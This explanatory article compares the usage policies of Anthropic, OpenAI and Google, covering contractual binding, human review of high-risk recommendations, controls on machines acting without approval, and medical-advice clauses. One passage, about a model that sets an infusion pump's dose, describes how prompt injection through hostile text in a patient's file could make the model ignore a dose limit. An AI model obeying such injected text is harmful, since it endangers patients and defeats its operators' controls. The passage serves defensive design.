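# Usage policies for AI products: limits on medical and financial advice, lethal force, covert persuasion and impersonation

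## What a usage policy is, whom it binds and how its rules are built

A usage policy is a published document in which a company that develops AI models lists what people may not do with its products, and what they may do only under certain conditions. Some companies call it an "acceptable use policy" or a "prohibited use policy". Developers write these rules because the same model can explain a blood test, recommend a stock, write letters in a politician's voice or sort targets for a drone, and the developer can't tell from the sale which of these the buyer intends.

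Three policies matter most in December 2026. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* covers the Claude models, and its current version took effect on 12 November 2026. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) cover ChatGPT and the models behind it, and date from 20 November. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) covers generative AI in the Google products that refer to it. Google's policy has four headings and a few hundred words, while Anthropic's has fifteen sections of universal prohibitions, followed by conditional rules.

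### Policy, contract, model and law

A usage policy becomes binding through a contract. Klyman (2024), in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, found that developers make their rules binding by writing them into the terms of service or the model's copyright licence. The terms of service are the whole agreement between company and customer, covering payment, data and liability as well as use, and the usage policy is one part of it. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) state that they are a contract that includes the policy, and OpenAI's *Business Terms* "refer to and incorporate" OpenAI's policy. This technique, called incorporation by reference, lets the developer rewrite the policy without renegotiating the contract. Anthropic reserved that right in an archived version of its commercial terms, so a customer who signed under one version of the policy could later be bound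 by a different one.

Usage policies cover what people do with a product, while a separate document sets how the model behaves. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes how the company's models should respond, and OpenAI trains them towards that description. The two kinds of document do not match exactly. Klyman points out that many developers train their models to be polite but do not block users from generating rude text. Conversely, Anthropic warns that triggering one of its automatic safeguards does not by itself mean that the user has violated anything. A model may also fail to behave as its developer intends, and OpenAI concedes in the *Model Spec* that its production models do not yet fully reflect it. Developers also publish model cards, which describe a model's intended and out-of-scope uses, but a model card is not an enforceable contract.

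Usage policies also differ from the law. OpenAI forbids political campaigning with its services, but campaigning is lawful in any democracy, so a candidate's office that runs its voter mailings through ChatGPT can break OpenAI's rule without breaking a statute. Whether ChatGPT will write the mailings depends on its training, not on the rule or the statute. All 30 policies in Klyman's sample ban illegal content, which makes a breach of law a breach of contract as well, but much of what the policies ban is legal. Complying with a policy does not excuse anyone from the law, and Anthropic and OpenAI both state this in their policies.

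Governments have begun to regulate usage policies, though lightly in the West. According to Klyman, the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to disclose their acceptable-use policies to the EU's AI Office and to firms that build on the models, but not to enforce those policies or ban any particular use. China's 2023 interim measures go further and require providers to act against users who break the law, by warning them, limiting functions or ending the service.

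### Who is bound, and by whom

Four parties usually stand in the chain. The developer trains the model and writes the policy. A cloud provider or reseller may sell access to it. A deployer builds the model into a product, say a symptom checker or a tutoring app, and the end user is the person who opens that product. (The companies' own vocabulary is looser. Anthropic calls everyone after itself a "user", and OpenAI calls the deployer "Customer".)

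Anthropic's usage policy applies to anyone who submits inputs to its products. It lists individuals using its apps, businesses using its API, customers who reach Claude through cloud providers and resellers, and the end users of products built on Claude. People who sign up for Claude directly have accepted the terms, but someone using a hospital's symptom checker built on Claude may never have seen them, so Anthropic depends on the hospital to apply the policy.

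The contracts vary in how strictly they hold customers responsible for their users' compliance. Anthropic's archived commercial terms required the customer to make "reasonable efforts" to have its own users comply. Its terms for buyers who come through a government reseller are stricter, stating that "Customer and its Users may only use the Services in compliance". OpenAI's Services Agreement makes the customer responsible for all activity under its account, including activity by people using the customer's own application, and the customer promises not to permit them to violate OpenAI's policies. The enterprise agreement of xAI (2025), the maker of Grok, states the underlying legal position most clearly. Giving end users access creates no direct contractual relationship between them and xAI, and the customer is responsible to xAI for each one. If an end user breaks the rules, the developer's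 contractual claim is therefore against the customer.

Some duties apply only to those who use a particular feature. Under OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), a business that uses the company's synthetic voice tool must disclose that the speech is AI-generated and require its end users to comply as well.

A cloud provider may carry models from many developers, each with its own usage policy. Klyman compared pairs of policies against a list of 127 prohibited uses and calculated the share on which both had a ban or both had none. Amazon's cloud service was then distributing models from seven developers, including Anthropic, whose policy agreed with each of the other six on less than 60 percent of the list. A cloud provider that wanted to honour every policy would have to enforce several quite different ones, and Klyman found little evidence that any had built the means to do so. OpenAI addressed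 part of this problem in its 2026 revision, which requires a business to get OpenAI's approval before giving third parties direct access to its models. An application that merely runs on the models does not need this approval.

*Terms of (Ab)Use* (Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) examines the November 2025 consumer terms of six services: Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini, Copilot, Mistral's Le Chat and ChatGPT. All six made the user solely responsible for ensuring that outputs met the provider's rules, and none explained how a user could do so. Users may be unable to meet this duty because they control only the prompt, while the company controls the model, the filters and the hidden instructions that accompany each request. The paper argues that such terms are potentially unfair under EU consumer law, which tests a contract term for good faith and for a significant imbalance between the parties.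 By the paper's account, no court ruling yet supports this argument, but its factual premise is hard to dispute. The argument is weaker for deployers, who can write instructions and add filters of their own.

### The parts of a rule

A well-drafted rule has up to six parts: an actor, an act, an object, an intent or effect, a condition and an exception. Google's impersonation rule has all six. It forbids "Impersonating an individual (living or dead) without explicit disclosure, in order to deceive."

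Google's rule prohibits impersonating an individual without disclosure and with intent to deceive. Because the object must be an individual, the rule doesn't cover a fake government agency, though Google's general ban on deceptive actions may well do so. The disclosure condition means that a museum that labels its talking likeness of Churchill as synthetic has not broken the rule. The intent requirement excludes a mimic whose audience knows it is an imitation. The rule's full scope also depends on the beginning and end of the policy. The beginning identifies the actor as everyone who interacts with generative AI in the products concerned. The end says Google "may make exceptions" for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic reasons, or where the public benefit substantially outweighs the harm.

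Changing one part of a rule produces a different rule. OpenAI bans the use of a person's likeness without consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity". This rule depends on possible effect, so a user who doesn't mean to fool anybody can still break it, and the exception is for consent rather than disclosure. An intent test is hard to apply because a developer reading a conversation can see the user's words but not their purpose. An effect test is easier to apply but catches more innocent people.

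A rule can depend just as much on who is acting. OpenAI forbids "building or offering AI tools" that give others tailored advice that requires a licence, unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. This wording is aimed at deployers, since someone who asks ChatGPT about their own rash is neither building nor offering a tool.

Rules also differ in how, if at all, a user can escape them, and on this point there are three types.

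- **Prohibited use.** OpenAI lists "real money gambling" among the things its services may not be used for, with no qualification.
- **Conditional use.** Google forbids automated decisions that materially harm a person's rights "without human supervision" in fields such as employment, healthcare and finance. With a supervisor in place, the use is allowed. Anthropic's equivalent is stricter and specifies who must review what.
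- **Use allowed by special approval.** OpenAI forbids national security, law enforcement and intelligence uses "without our review and approval".

The last two kinds of rule are worded alike, since each bans something "without" a further step, but they differ in who can lift the ban. A deployer can satisfy a conditional rule itself, by hiring the reviewer or adding the notice, whereas only the developer can grant approval, and it can refuse. OpenAI ties its approvals to a named partner, a use and a set of conditions. Anthropic runs application programmes for cybersecurity and life-science work that its safeguards would otherwise block, and it reserves the right to write different restrictions into contracts with government customers.

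This last type of rule limits what anyone can learn from the public text. When the latest revision took effect, OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) stated that express permissions in existing agreements continue to apply, but outsiders cannot read those agreements. Klyman had already noted in 2024 that a developer and its client know what the client may do, while regulators and the public have to guess.

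### From case-by-case review to general rules

Businesses once normally submitted their applications to OpenAI for approval. The changelog on OpenAI's policy page begins in February 2021, with a note that generators of tweets and Instagram posts were not allowed. In March 2021 the company added detailed case-by-case requirements, and by November 2021 the policy listed uses that OpenAI would almost always approve.

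OpenAI dismantled this system in late 2022. In October it stopped making businesses wait for approval after they had submitted an application, and on 9 November it dropped registration altogether and turned to a mixture of automated and manual monitoring. The changelog gives no reason, but reviewing every application by hand would hardly have been feasible after ChatGPT came out that same month. Without reviewers to screen applications, OpenAI relied more on its written rules, which it revised repeatedly. In February 2023 it merged separate policies on use cases and on content. In January 2024 it reportedly deleted a line that had banned "military and warfare" uses. In October 2025 it adopted a single set of policies for all its products.

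The revision that OpenAI announced on 21 October 2026 tightened several rules and restored prior approval for the access intermediaries described above. It also changed the rule on automation. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) had required human review of high-stakes "decisions", while the current text covers high-stakes "actions", explicitly including transactions and submissions. OpenAI calls this a clarification, but it is a substantive change for businesses whose AI agents file forms or move money.

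Anthropic's policy developed in a similar way, though it started out shorter. In *Updating our Usage Policy* (2024), Anthropic merged its lists of prohibited uses and prohibited business cases into one set of standards for everybody, and introduced its requirements for high-risk uses. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*, counts five versions since September 2023. In the newest, eleven named areas replace seven broad high-risk categories, and six kinds of physical action by machines have been added. A longer list does not necessarily cover more uses. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024) treated any integration "related to financial decisions" as high-risk, while the investment clause that replaced part of this covers only personalised recommendations about specific investment products. A budgeting app is therefore much less likely to be covered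 now than under the old wording.

### What developers prohibit

Klyman's study remains the broadest survey, though its data stop in April 2024 and are now dated. He collected the policies of 30 developers, 19 of them based in the United States, and found 127 distinct prohibited uses. Misinformation and harassment were the most common, each explicitly banned in 26 policies, followed by privacy violations, discrimination and harm to children, with 21 each. Far fewer policies covered specialised matters. Eight restricted medical advice, seven dealt with weapons, and five restricted legal and financial advice. Anthropic's policy had the most prohibitions, 69, compared with 46 for OpenAI, 44 for Meta and six for the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi.

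These numbers measure how explicit a policy is, not how strict it is. Klyman counted a use only where a policy named it in nearly identical words, and a catch-all ban on illegal activity covers many uses that a policy doesn't name. Developers who release their models for download averaged 24.5 prohibitions, compared with 20 for those who keep their models closed. One of his explanations is that developers of downloadable models often cannot enforce the rules against individual users, so an extra ban is little burden to them.

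A newer comparison adds xAI and the Chinese developer DeepSeek. In *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms*, Davidson, Burnat and colleagues (2026) sorted five companies' terms, collected in November 2025, into 15 categories. Anthropic had rules in all 15, OpenAI in 13, Google in 10, DeepSeek in 8 and xAI in 7. Only Anthropic and OpenAI had rules on developing weapons. All but DeepSeek set requirements for high-risk uses.

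The ranking is open to some doubt. Davidson and colleagues took their categories from the headings of Anthropic's and OpenAI's own documents, which favors those two companies. Some of the blanks in the table are also doubtful. It shows no Google rule on privacy, but the Google policy then in force prohibited violating people's privacy and tracking them without consent. The comparison does establish that all five companies prohibit illegal activity, violence and hate, harm to children, and abuse of the platform, and that they agree much less on other rules.

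The Future of Free Speech (2025), a think tank at Vanderbilt University, examined rules on hate speech and disinformation from eight developers, including Alibaba, Meta and Mistral, and found them generally vague. Only Mistral specified precisely which groups its hate-speech rule protects. xAI had no hate-speech rule in mid-2025. Davidson and colleagues report that xAI had a ban on inciting "violence or hateful behavior" a few months later, but their category combines the two, so the findings may not conflict.

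*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) compares the restrictions on five models that anyone can download: Meta's Llama 4, Google's Gemma, DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and the image generator Stable Diffusion. All five restrict harmful, unlawful and deceptive uses, but only DeepSeek's licence lists military use among its restrictions, and only Stable Diffusion's lists medical and legal uses. Chinese developers' policies also contain prohibitions with no Western counterpart. In Klyman's sample, Baidu and DeepSeek both banned content that subverts state power or damages the honour of the state, in language that closely follows Chinese regulation.

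All of these surveys go out of date quickly. Klyman listed Anthropic among nine developers that explicitly banned political content, and Anthropic's 2024 policy forbade promoting any candidate or party. Anthropic's November 2026 policy has no such general ban, though it forbids deceiving voters. OpenAI still bans campaigning outright.

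## Uses allowed only when a qualified person reviews the output

A hospital may use Claude to suggest a diagnosis, and a bank may use it to assess a borrower, but only if a qualified person checks the result before anyone acts on it. Anthropic sets out this condition at length, with definitions and exceptions. OpenAI states a similar condition in two sentences and a list, and Google does so in one clause. All three assume that a person reviewing the model's output will notice its errors.

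### The eleven areas in Anthropic's policy

The rule depends on the defined term "High-risk AI Recommendation", which means a recommendation that someone uses Anthropic's products to provide in any of eleven areas. In law, medicine and finance, this is mostly advice to a person, while in the other eight areas it is a decision about a person.

| Area | What Anthropic counts as a high-risk recommendation |
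|---|---|
| Legal | Advising someone on their rights, their liability or a specific legal matter; preparing documents for them to sign or file |
| Medical | Diagnosing; starting, stopping or changing a treatment or dose; interpreting one person's symptoms or test results. Mental health is included |
| Finance | Personalised recommendations about specific investment products; advice on a person's own taxes; preparing their tax return |
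| Credit | Approving, refusing, pricing or limiting a loan or credit line; scoring creditworthiness for that purpose |
| Insurance | Underwriting and pricing; deciding claims, coverage or medical necessity; cancelling a policy |
| Housing | Approving, refusing or ranking applications to rent or buy; starting an eviction or foreclosure |
| Employment | Screening and ranking candidates; hiring and promoting; setting shifts or pay; evaluating, disciplining or dismissing workers |
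| Education and credentials | Admissions; grading exams that decide admission, graduation or a licence, except multiple-choice tests; findings of academic misconduct |
| Healthcare access | Setting triage or waiting-list priority; deciding who is eligible for care, or ending it |
| Public benefits and services | Deciding eligibility for benefits or essential services, and their amount |
| Legal status and adjudication | Deciding or recommending the outcome of civil, administrative or arbitral cases; immigration, asylum and citizenship |

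The table omits criminal justice because Anthropic prohibits that use outright. A tribunal may use Claude to recommend the outcome of a contract dispute if a qualified person reviews the recommendation, but no court may use it to suggest a prison sentence.

The word "recommendation" makes the rule broader than one about automated decisions. An employer that has Claude rank a hundred applicants is still subject to the requirements when a manager makes the final choice, because the ranking itself is on the list. The manager's choice satisfies the rule only if the manager actually reviews the ranking.

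### Review and disclosure

Anthropic defines a qualified person as someone who has the training or experience to evaluate the output in the relevant field, and a licence where the law requires one for the underlying activity. An experienced recruiter can therefore review a shortlist without a certificate, but a treatment plan will normally need review by a licensed clinician.

The qualified person must "meaningfully review" the recommendation and have the authority to change it. The review has to happen before advice reaches someone who might rely on it, or before anyone carries out a decision. A clinic breaks this rule if it sends patients an AI reading of their blood tests overnight and has a doctor confirm it the next morning, even if the doctor finds every reading correct. The reviewer remains responsible for the accuracy and appropriateness of the result.

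The second duty is disclosure. The deployer must clearly tell whoever receives the advice, or is the subject of the decision, that AI helped produce it, but doesn't have to name Claude or Anthropic. Deployers of consumer chatbots have a separate duty to tell people that they are talking to an AI. If local law conflicts with these duties or demands more, Anthropic tells users to follow the law.

### What falls outside the rule

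Anthropic exempts work from this review requirement if it relates to a high-risk recommendation but does not provide one. The largest exemption is for general information. A deployer may have Claude explain a law, or how a treatment or investing works, as long as Claude does not apply the explanation to the individual's circumstances. Education on sleep, stress, nutrition or exercise is also exempt.

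Claude may also help someone understand a diagnosis or decision that a qualified person has already given them. That exclusion does not cover new recommendations, which can easily come up in the same conversation. A patient who asks what "stage 2 hypertension" means in a doctor's letter is asking for an explanation, but if the patient then asks whether to double the dose, an answer would be a new medical recommendation. A deployer who relies on this exclusion has to design the product to handle both kinds of question.

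Internal drafts, research and summaries need no review under this rule unless they are the final recommendation someone receives. A law firm can have Claude summarise a thousand pages of evidence for its own lawyers without telling the client. Business operations that do not involve advice or decisions about a specific individual are also exempt.

Anthropic also exempts using Claude to carry out a decision a person has already made, or to apply a fixed formula without exercising judgment about the individual. A landlord could apparently have Claude reject every applicant below a set income with nobody reviewing the rejections. An applicant rejected by a formula is no better off than one rejected by the model's judgment, so the exemption makes sense only if the danger lies in that judgment rather than in automation itself.

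Where the law permits it, a deployer may also act without a reviewer on a "wholly favorable" recommendation in four situations: paying an insurance claim, approving coverage for care that a clinician has ordered, granting eligibility for a healthcare service, and granting or continuing a public benefit. A partial approval, a reduced amount or an approval with conditions does not qualify.

Loans and job offers are not among the four, though most applicants would consider them favourable. Anthropic does not explain why in the policy. One plausible reason is that a loan can ruin a borrower who cannot repay it, and a job offer to one candidate usually means rejection for the others.

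### Whether the rule still stops at consumers

Anthropic has changed what this rule covers several times. An older version required a professional to review content that a business provided to its consumers. The June 2024 version covered content for consumers or the general public and decisions about an individual. For other material, human review was "strongly encouraged but not mandatory". In August 2025, Anthropic announced in its *Usage policy update* (2025) that the requirements applied only to outputs that were "consumer-facing, and not for business to business interactions".

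The November 2026 policy no longer has that limit. The phrase "consumer-facing" still appears in the rule on chatbots but not in the high-risk section, whose requirements apply to "anyone who uses our products" to make a high-risk recommendation. Those requirements now depend on whether the advice or decision concerns a particular individual. A market forecast that one company sells to another is still outside the rule, but because it concerns no individual, not because the buyer is a business.

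The difference matters most to firms that sell software to employers, landlords and insurers. In 2025, a vendor that sold applicant-ranking software only to businesses could have cited Anthropic's announcement to argue that the requirements did not apply. That argument was weak even then, because the clause itself, which ConductAtlas' *High-Risk Use Case Operator Safeguard Requirements* reproduces, covered "subjective decision-making directly affecting individuals or consumers". The 2026 wording rules out that argument because candidate ranking is on the list no matter who the customer is.

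The 2026 update also seems to have widened the duty to disclose, although Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) describes most of the revisions as clarifications of existing rules. Cornelißen (2026), in *Claudes neue Usage Policy*, a German guide for product teams, reports the company's position that the duties themselves are unchanged. The older clause in ConductAtlas' copy required disclosure "if model outputs are presented directly to individuals or consumers". Under that wording, an employer that used Claude to sort applications and showed the applicants nothing had no clear duty to disclose. The employer now has that duty because the applicants are the subjects of the decision.

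The rule has become looser in two other respects. The 2025 clause required a "qualified professional in that field", but a person with relevant experience is now enough where the law requires no licence. The rule also no longer covers automated publishing. Rijo points out that the previous version required human review and AI disclosure for content generated automatically for an outside audience. A news site that publishes Claude's match reports unread no longer breaches this part of the policy, although the bans on disinformation and deception still apply.

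### Machines that act without approval

The controls on physical action, new in 2026, apply when hardware acts on Claude's outputs without human approval and the hardware, or equipment linked to it, can do any of six things:

- move through a space where people may be present, as a vehicle, drone or mobile robot does;
- apply force that could injure someone, as with a press, a hoist or a robot arm;
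- control hazardous energy or materials, such as high voltage, open flame, strong lasers or dangerous chemicals;
- act on the human body, by giving a drug or radiation dose or by moving an instrument inside tissue;
- control safety systems, including alarms, fire suppression, emergency shut-offs and locks that could confine a person;
- run an industrial process in which a fault could injure workers or the public, including indirectly through contaminated food or defective products.

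For all six, Anthropic requires a qualified individual who can observe the equipment and stop it at any time. If that person steps in, or the link to Anthropic's services drops, the machine has to halt or stay in a safe condition. The equipment itself, or a controller that does not depend on the model's output, must enforce any safety limits, such as those on speed, reach, temperature or dose.

To illustrate the last requirement, suppose that Claude adjusts the rate at which an infusion pump gives a patient painkiller overnight, and that the safe maximum is 5 millilitres an hour. The pump's own controller has to refuse any higher rate. A limit written only in Claude's instructions is not enough, because a model can misread an instruction, and hostile text in the patient's file might cause it to ignore one. Anthropic lists this kind of manipulation, called prompt injection, among the risks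 users should assess before connecting a model to hardware.

Unlike the reviewer in the rule on recommendations, the human here does not have to approve each action in advance, which would defeat the purpose of a warehouse robot. If a qualified person reviews the commands before the equipment executes them, the physical-action controls no longer apply. A factory can therefore either check Claude's toolpaths beforehand or supervise the machine while it runs. Anthropic does not say how many machines one person may supervise. One operator watching forty delivery robots on screens might satisfy the wording, provided the operator can see each robot and stop it, though that becomes less plausible as the number grows.

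Household devices are exempt if they operate within the manufacturer's built-in limits and the worst possible outcome is discomfort or inconvenience. Equipment that Claude monitors but does not control is also exempt, as is laboratory automation that handles non-hazardous materials inside enclosed instruments. The controls do not replace machinery, aviation or medical-device law, and they do not permit uses that Anthropic bans elsewhere, such as armed drones, even if a supervisor can stop them.

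### OpenAI's and Google's versions

OpenAI prohibits the "automation of high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review". An action is high-stakes if it materially affects a person's rights, safety, access to essential services or "other consequential interests". OpenAI names twelve sensitive areas. Most match Anthropic's eleven, but Anthropic has no equivalent for critical infrastructure, product safety components, or national security, intelligence and law enforcement. Anthropic's list is closed, while OpenAI introduces its list with "such as", so a deployer cannot be sure that an area OpenAI doesn't list is exempt.

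OpenAI's rule is aimed at AI that acts rather than advises. It covers an AI agent that files a visa application on its own, even though the agent decides nothing about the applicant. Advice falls mainly under a separate clause on tailored advice that requires a licence. OpenAI does not define human review. The rule does not require the reviewer to know the field, have the power to change the result or answer for it afterwards, and it does not require anyone to tell the affected person about the AI.

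Google's ban on unsupervised automated decisions applies only where they have a "material detrimental impact on individual rights". Its examples of high-risk domains are employment, healthcare, finance, legal matters, housing, insurance and social welfare. Supervision is a weaker word than review, because a reviewer looks at a case, whereas a supervisor might watch a system that handles thousands of cases and step in only when something seems wrong. Google doesn't say which it means. The clause doesn't require disclosure either. Both Google and OpenAI may make exceptions.

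### One treatment request under three policies

A health insurer might use a language model to handle requests for treatment. For example, a surgeon orders twelve sessions of physiotherapy for a patient after a knee operation. The model reads the request, the medical notes and the terms of the plan, then recommends that the insurer approve all, some or none of the sessions.

If the model recommends all twelve, an insurer using Claude may approve them at once without a reviewer, because a clinician ordered the care and the decision is wholly favourable. Anthropic waives only the review, so on a literal reading the insurer must still tell the patient that AI was involved. Google's rule does not apply, because the approval is not detrimental to the patient. OpenAI's policy is the strictest here, perhaps unintentionally. An approval materially affects a person's access to care just as a refusal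 does, and the policy does not exempt favourable decisions. Read literally, it requires a human to review every approval, although OpenAI seems unlikely to pursue an insurer for approving care without that review.

If the model recommends six physiotherapy sessions instead of twelve, Anthropic's policy does not let the insurer treat the case as an approval, because a partial approval is not wholly favourable. Someone qualified to judge the need for physiotherapy must review the recommendation before the insurer acts on it, and if local law reserves such judgments for a doctor, the reviewer must be a doctor. OpenAI requires human review but does not specify the reviewer's qualifications. Google's rule depends on whether losing six sessions is a material detriment to the patient's rights. It very probably is if the plan entitles the patient to necessary care, but the insurer could more easily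 argue against review than under the other two policies.

All three rules apply to a full refusal. An insurer using Claude needs a qualified reviewer and must tell the patient about the AI. An insurer using an OpenAI model needs a human reviewer, and one using a Google model covered by the policy needs human supervision. An insurer that wanted one procedure for all three could have a clinician review every recommendation, including full approvals, and mention the AI in every letter.

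Now suppose the patient's plan lapsed a month ago, and the software refuses every request on a lapsed plan. Anthropic's exclusion for fixed rules seems to apply because the model exercises no judgment, so the insurer would need no reviewer. OpenAI and Google have no such exclusion, so under their policies the refusal is still an automated decision against a person in a sensitive field. The patient would probably prefer OpenAI's and Google's approach, since payment records are sometimes wrong.

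The model might instead ask the surgeon for more paperwork. This request is neither an approval nor a denial, and it does not clearly fit any item on Anthropic's list, but it could leave a patient without physiotherapy for six weeks while the form goes back and forth. OpenAI's phrase "other steps that materially affect" a person is broad enough to cover such a delay.

### Whether reviewers catch the errors

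The reviewer protects the patient only by noticing when the recommendation is wrong. None of the three policies offers evidence that reviewers do notice, and a well-known reason to doubt it is automation bias, the tendency of people to defer to a machine's output. Psychologists have studied this bias experimentally since the 1990s, at first in simulated cockpits and later in medical decisions, and have found it in trained professionals as well as novices. They distinguish errors of omission, in which a person overlooks a problem because the machine did not flag it, from errors of commission, in which a person follows the machine's wrong advice even though contrary evidence is available.

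Both mistakes could happen in the physiotherapy case. Suppose a letter on page 40 of the patient's file describes a complication after the operation, and Claude overlooks it and recommends six sessions. A nurse who reviews the recommendation might never open page 40, or might read the letter and assume Claude had taken it into account. The exclusion for internal summaries makes the first mistake more likely. Anthropic allows the insurer to have Claude summarize the file for its own staff, so the nurse may be checking Claude's recommendation against a summary in which Claude also missed the letter.

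The number of errors that survive review is the number the model makes multiplied by the share the reviewer misses. If a model recommends 1,000 refusals to an insurer and 50 are wrong, a reviewer who catches 40 of the errors leaves ten patients wrongly refused, while one who catches ten leaves 40. The insurer cannot easily tell which reviewer it has, because a low rate of overturned recommendations can result from an excellent model or from a reviewer who has stopped reading the cases. The second reviewer overturns 1 percent of the recommendations, but so would a perfect reviewer working with a model that made only ten mistakes.

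Anthropic's wording addresses part of the problem. It rules out a clerk who clicks "confirm" on medical decisions, because the clerk is not qualified, and a doctor who may not change the outcome, because the doctor lacks the required authority. Making reviewers responsible for the result also gives them a reason to examine the case. But the policy sets no minimum time per case, no maximum caseload and no requirement that the reviewer see the original file. A licensed doctor who gets thirty seconds for each refusal meets every condition except "meaningfully", and the policy doesn't specify how much a reviewer must read to meet that one. OpenAI's "human review" and Google's "human supervision" are even less specific.

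A deployer that wanted meaningful review could go further than the policies require. It could have the reviewer record a judgment before seeing the model's output, so that the reviewer can't defer to it. It could also mix in cases whose correct answers it already knows and count how many planted errors the reviewer finds, which would distinguish the two explanations for a low overturn rate. Page references beside each claim in the model's output would make the file quicker to check, but they would not help with a letter missing from that output. However, a reviewer who works through every file independently takes about as long as one without AI, and the insurer bought the system to save that time. Independent judgments on a random sample of cases would take less time and would at least let the insurer estimate how many errors get through.

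The rule can reasonably be defended even if reviewers miss many errors. People who decide alone also make mistakes, so a nurse reviewing a model's output should be compared with an unaided nurse. If the model and the nurse err on different cases, they can do better together than either would alone. Automation bias weakens this defence, because a nurse who defers to the model makes its mistakes as well as her own. The rule also makes an identifiable person answerable for the decision, which helps a patient who wants to contest it, whether or not that person read all of the output.

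When Claude controls a machine, Anthropic relies on more than human attention. For example, an infusion pump's dose limit still applies if the nurse looks away. The policy requires no comparable safeguard for recommendations, such as a second review of any refusal that would interrupt treatment.

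## Medical advice: the rule, the products and the evidence

OpenAI has restricted medical uses of its models since at least February 2023 and has rewritten the restriction three times. In that time, it went from warning that its models were not trained to give medical information to inviting patients to connect their medical records to ChatGPT. Anthropic and Google have also released health products while keeping medical restrictions in their policies.

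### Four versions of OpenAI's clause

| Version | What the clause restricted | What lifted the restriction |
|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | Telling people whether they have a health condition, or how to cure or treat one | Nothing |
| January 2024 | Tailored medical, legal or financial advice | Review by a qualified professional, and disclosure of the AI and its limitations |
| October 2025 | Providing tailored advice that requires a licence | "Appropriate involvement" of a licensed professional |
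| November 2026 | Building or offering AI tools that give others such advice | The same |

OpenAI's 2023 policy was stricter about medicine than about law or finance. A deployer could offer tailored legal or financial advice if a qualified person reviewed it, but could not offer a diagnosis even with review. A fuller text from that year, which *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) quotes, added that nobody should use OpenAI's platforms to triage or manage life-threatening problems. The models still answered medical questions. The paper lists the clause among restrictions "that are not prevented" and illustrates this with a dialogue about diagnosis and treatment.

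In January 2024 OpenAI gave medicine the same exception as law and finance. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) compares that wording with the rules of Meta and Google, which banned the "unauthorized or unlicensed practice" of a profession. OpenAI's rule was broader. It covered a wellness app that told a user how to treat her back pain, even if no law reserved such advice for doctors, while Meta's and Google's rules applied only where licensing law did. According to Bai (2024), in *OpenAI introduces acceptable uses for API and custom GPTs*, OpenAI also stopped accepting GPTs aimed at "performing regulated activities" in its store for GPTs, the customised versions of ChatGPT that users build and share.

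The October 2025 version limited the clause to advice that requires a licence, which brought it closer to Meta's and Google's policies. It also dropped the duty to disclose and replaced "review" with the weaker "involvement". A doctor who writes an app's questions but never reads its answers is involved in some sense, and OpenAI did not explain when involvement is appropriate.

The current 2026 wording specifies that the clause covers those who build or offer AI tools. Under the 2025 wording, a health coach who pasted a client's symptoms into ChatGPT and forwarded the reply was arguably providing tailored medical advice. The current clause doesn't seem to apply to the coach, who has neither built nor offered an AI tool, although a state's law against practising medicine without a licence still might. A new sentence also forbids suggesting that the AI holds professional credentials. OpenAI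 doesn't single out this clause in its summary of the November changes, which mentions only clarified "requirements for high-stakes uses".

### The ban that never happened

A few days after the October 2025 version took effect, the betting platform Kalshi posted that ChatGPT would "no longer provide health or legal advice". Kalshi later deleted the post, but the claim had already spread. *OpenAI Sets Policy Against Legal, Medical Advice* (Kang, 2025) told lawyers that individuals could not use OpenAI's products to provide any legal or medical advice. CLEAR, an association of professional regulators, described diagnosis and prescribing as outside "the system's permitted scope" in its notice *OpenAI restricted from providing advice that requires professional licensing*.

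Karan Singhal, who leads OpenAI's health AI work, replied that the policy language on medical and legal advice was "not a new change to our terms" and that ChatGPT would continue to help people understand health information. Roth compared the old and new texts in *No, ChatGPT hasn't added a ban on giving legal and health advice* and found them similar. OpenAI had merged three documents into one, which drew attention to a restriction that few people had read in its earlier form.

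The clause was easy to misread because it prohibited the "provision" of tailored advice without saying who the provider was, and in everyday speech ChatGPT provides the advice. Kalshi and others therefore took a rule about what customers may do with the service as a statement of what the service would do for them. The supposed ban also looked like a dramatic reversal because OpenAI had promoted health advice as one of ChatGPT's uses when it released GPT-5, as Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT will still offer medical and legal advice* reports.

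If the clause did not change the model's answers, its purpose was presumably legal. In Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* (2025), the lawyer Brenda Leong read it as an attempt to shift as much responsibility as possible to the user. Another lawyer, Oliver Roberts, suggested that OpenAI could countersue a user who accused it of malpractice, because that user would have broken the terms by asking. The 2026 wording largely removes that argument because the clause no longer covers people who ask about their own health. OpenAI would have to rely on its other disclaimers.

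### Health products from the same companies

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026 as a separate space inside ChatGPT where users can connect medical records, Apple Health and fitness apps. In *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026), OpenAI said that more than 230 million people a week already asked ChatGPT about health. It said the product could help users understand recent test results, prepare for appointments and plan their diet and exercise, but was "not intended for diagnosis or treatment". OpenAI first gave access to a small group of early users, then on 23 July began opening the product to adults throughout the United States.

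OpenAI also sells to the medical profession. It offers ChatGPT for Healthcare to organisations and ChatGPT for Clinicians to individual practitioners. In September 2026, it announced tools that let healthcare organisations connect ChatGPT to their patients' records (Broderick, 2026, *OpenAI announces new tools that connect ChatGPT with authorized patient records*).

In the service terms for all of these products, OpenAI states that its services are not intended for diagnosing or treating any health condition. Because clinicians consult the software about their patients, this statement makes more sense as a regulatory position than as a description. American law defines a medical device largely by whether it is intended for uses such as diagnosis and treatment. The special terms for ChatGPT for Healthcare fit the same explanation. Clinicians may not rely "primarily or solely" on its output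 or use it to analyse medical images, ECG waveforms or genomic sequences. These limits closely follow the conditions under which a 2016 federal statute exempts decision-support software for professionals from regulation as a device.

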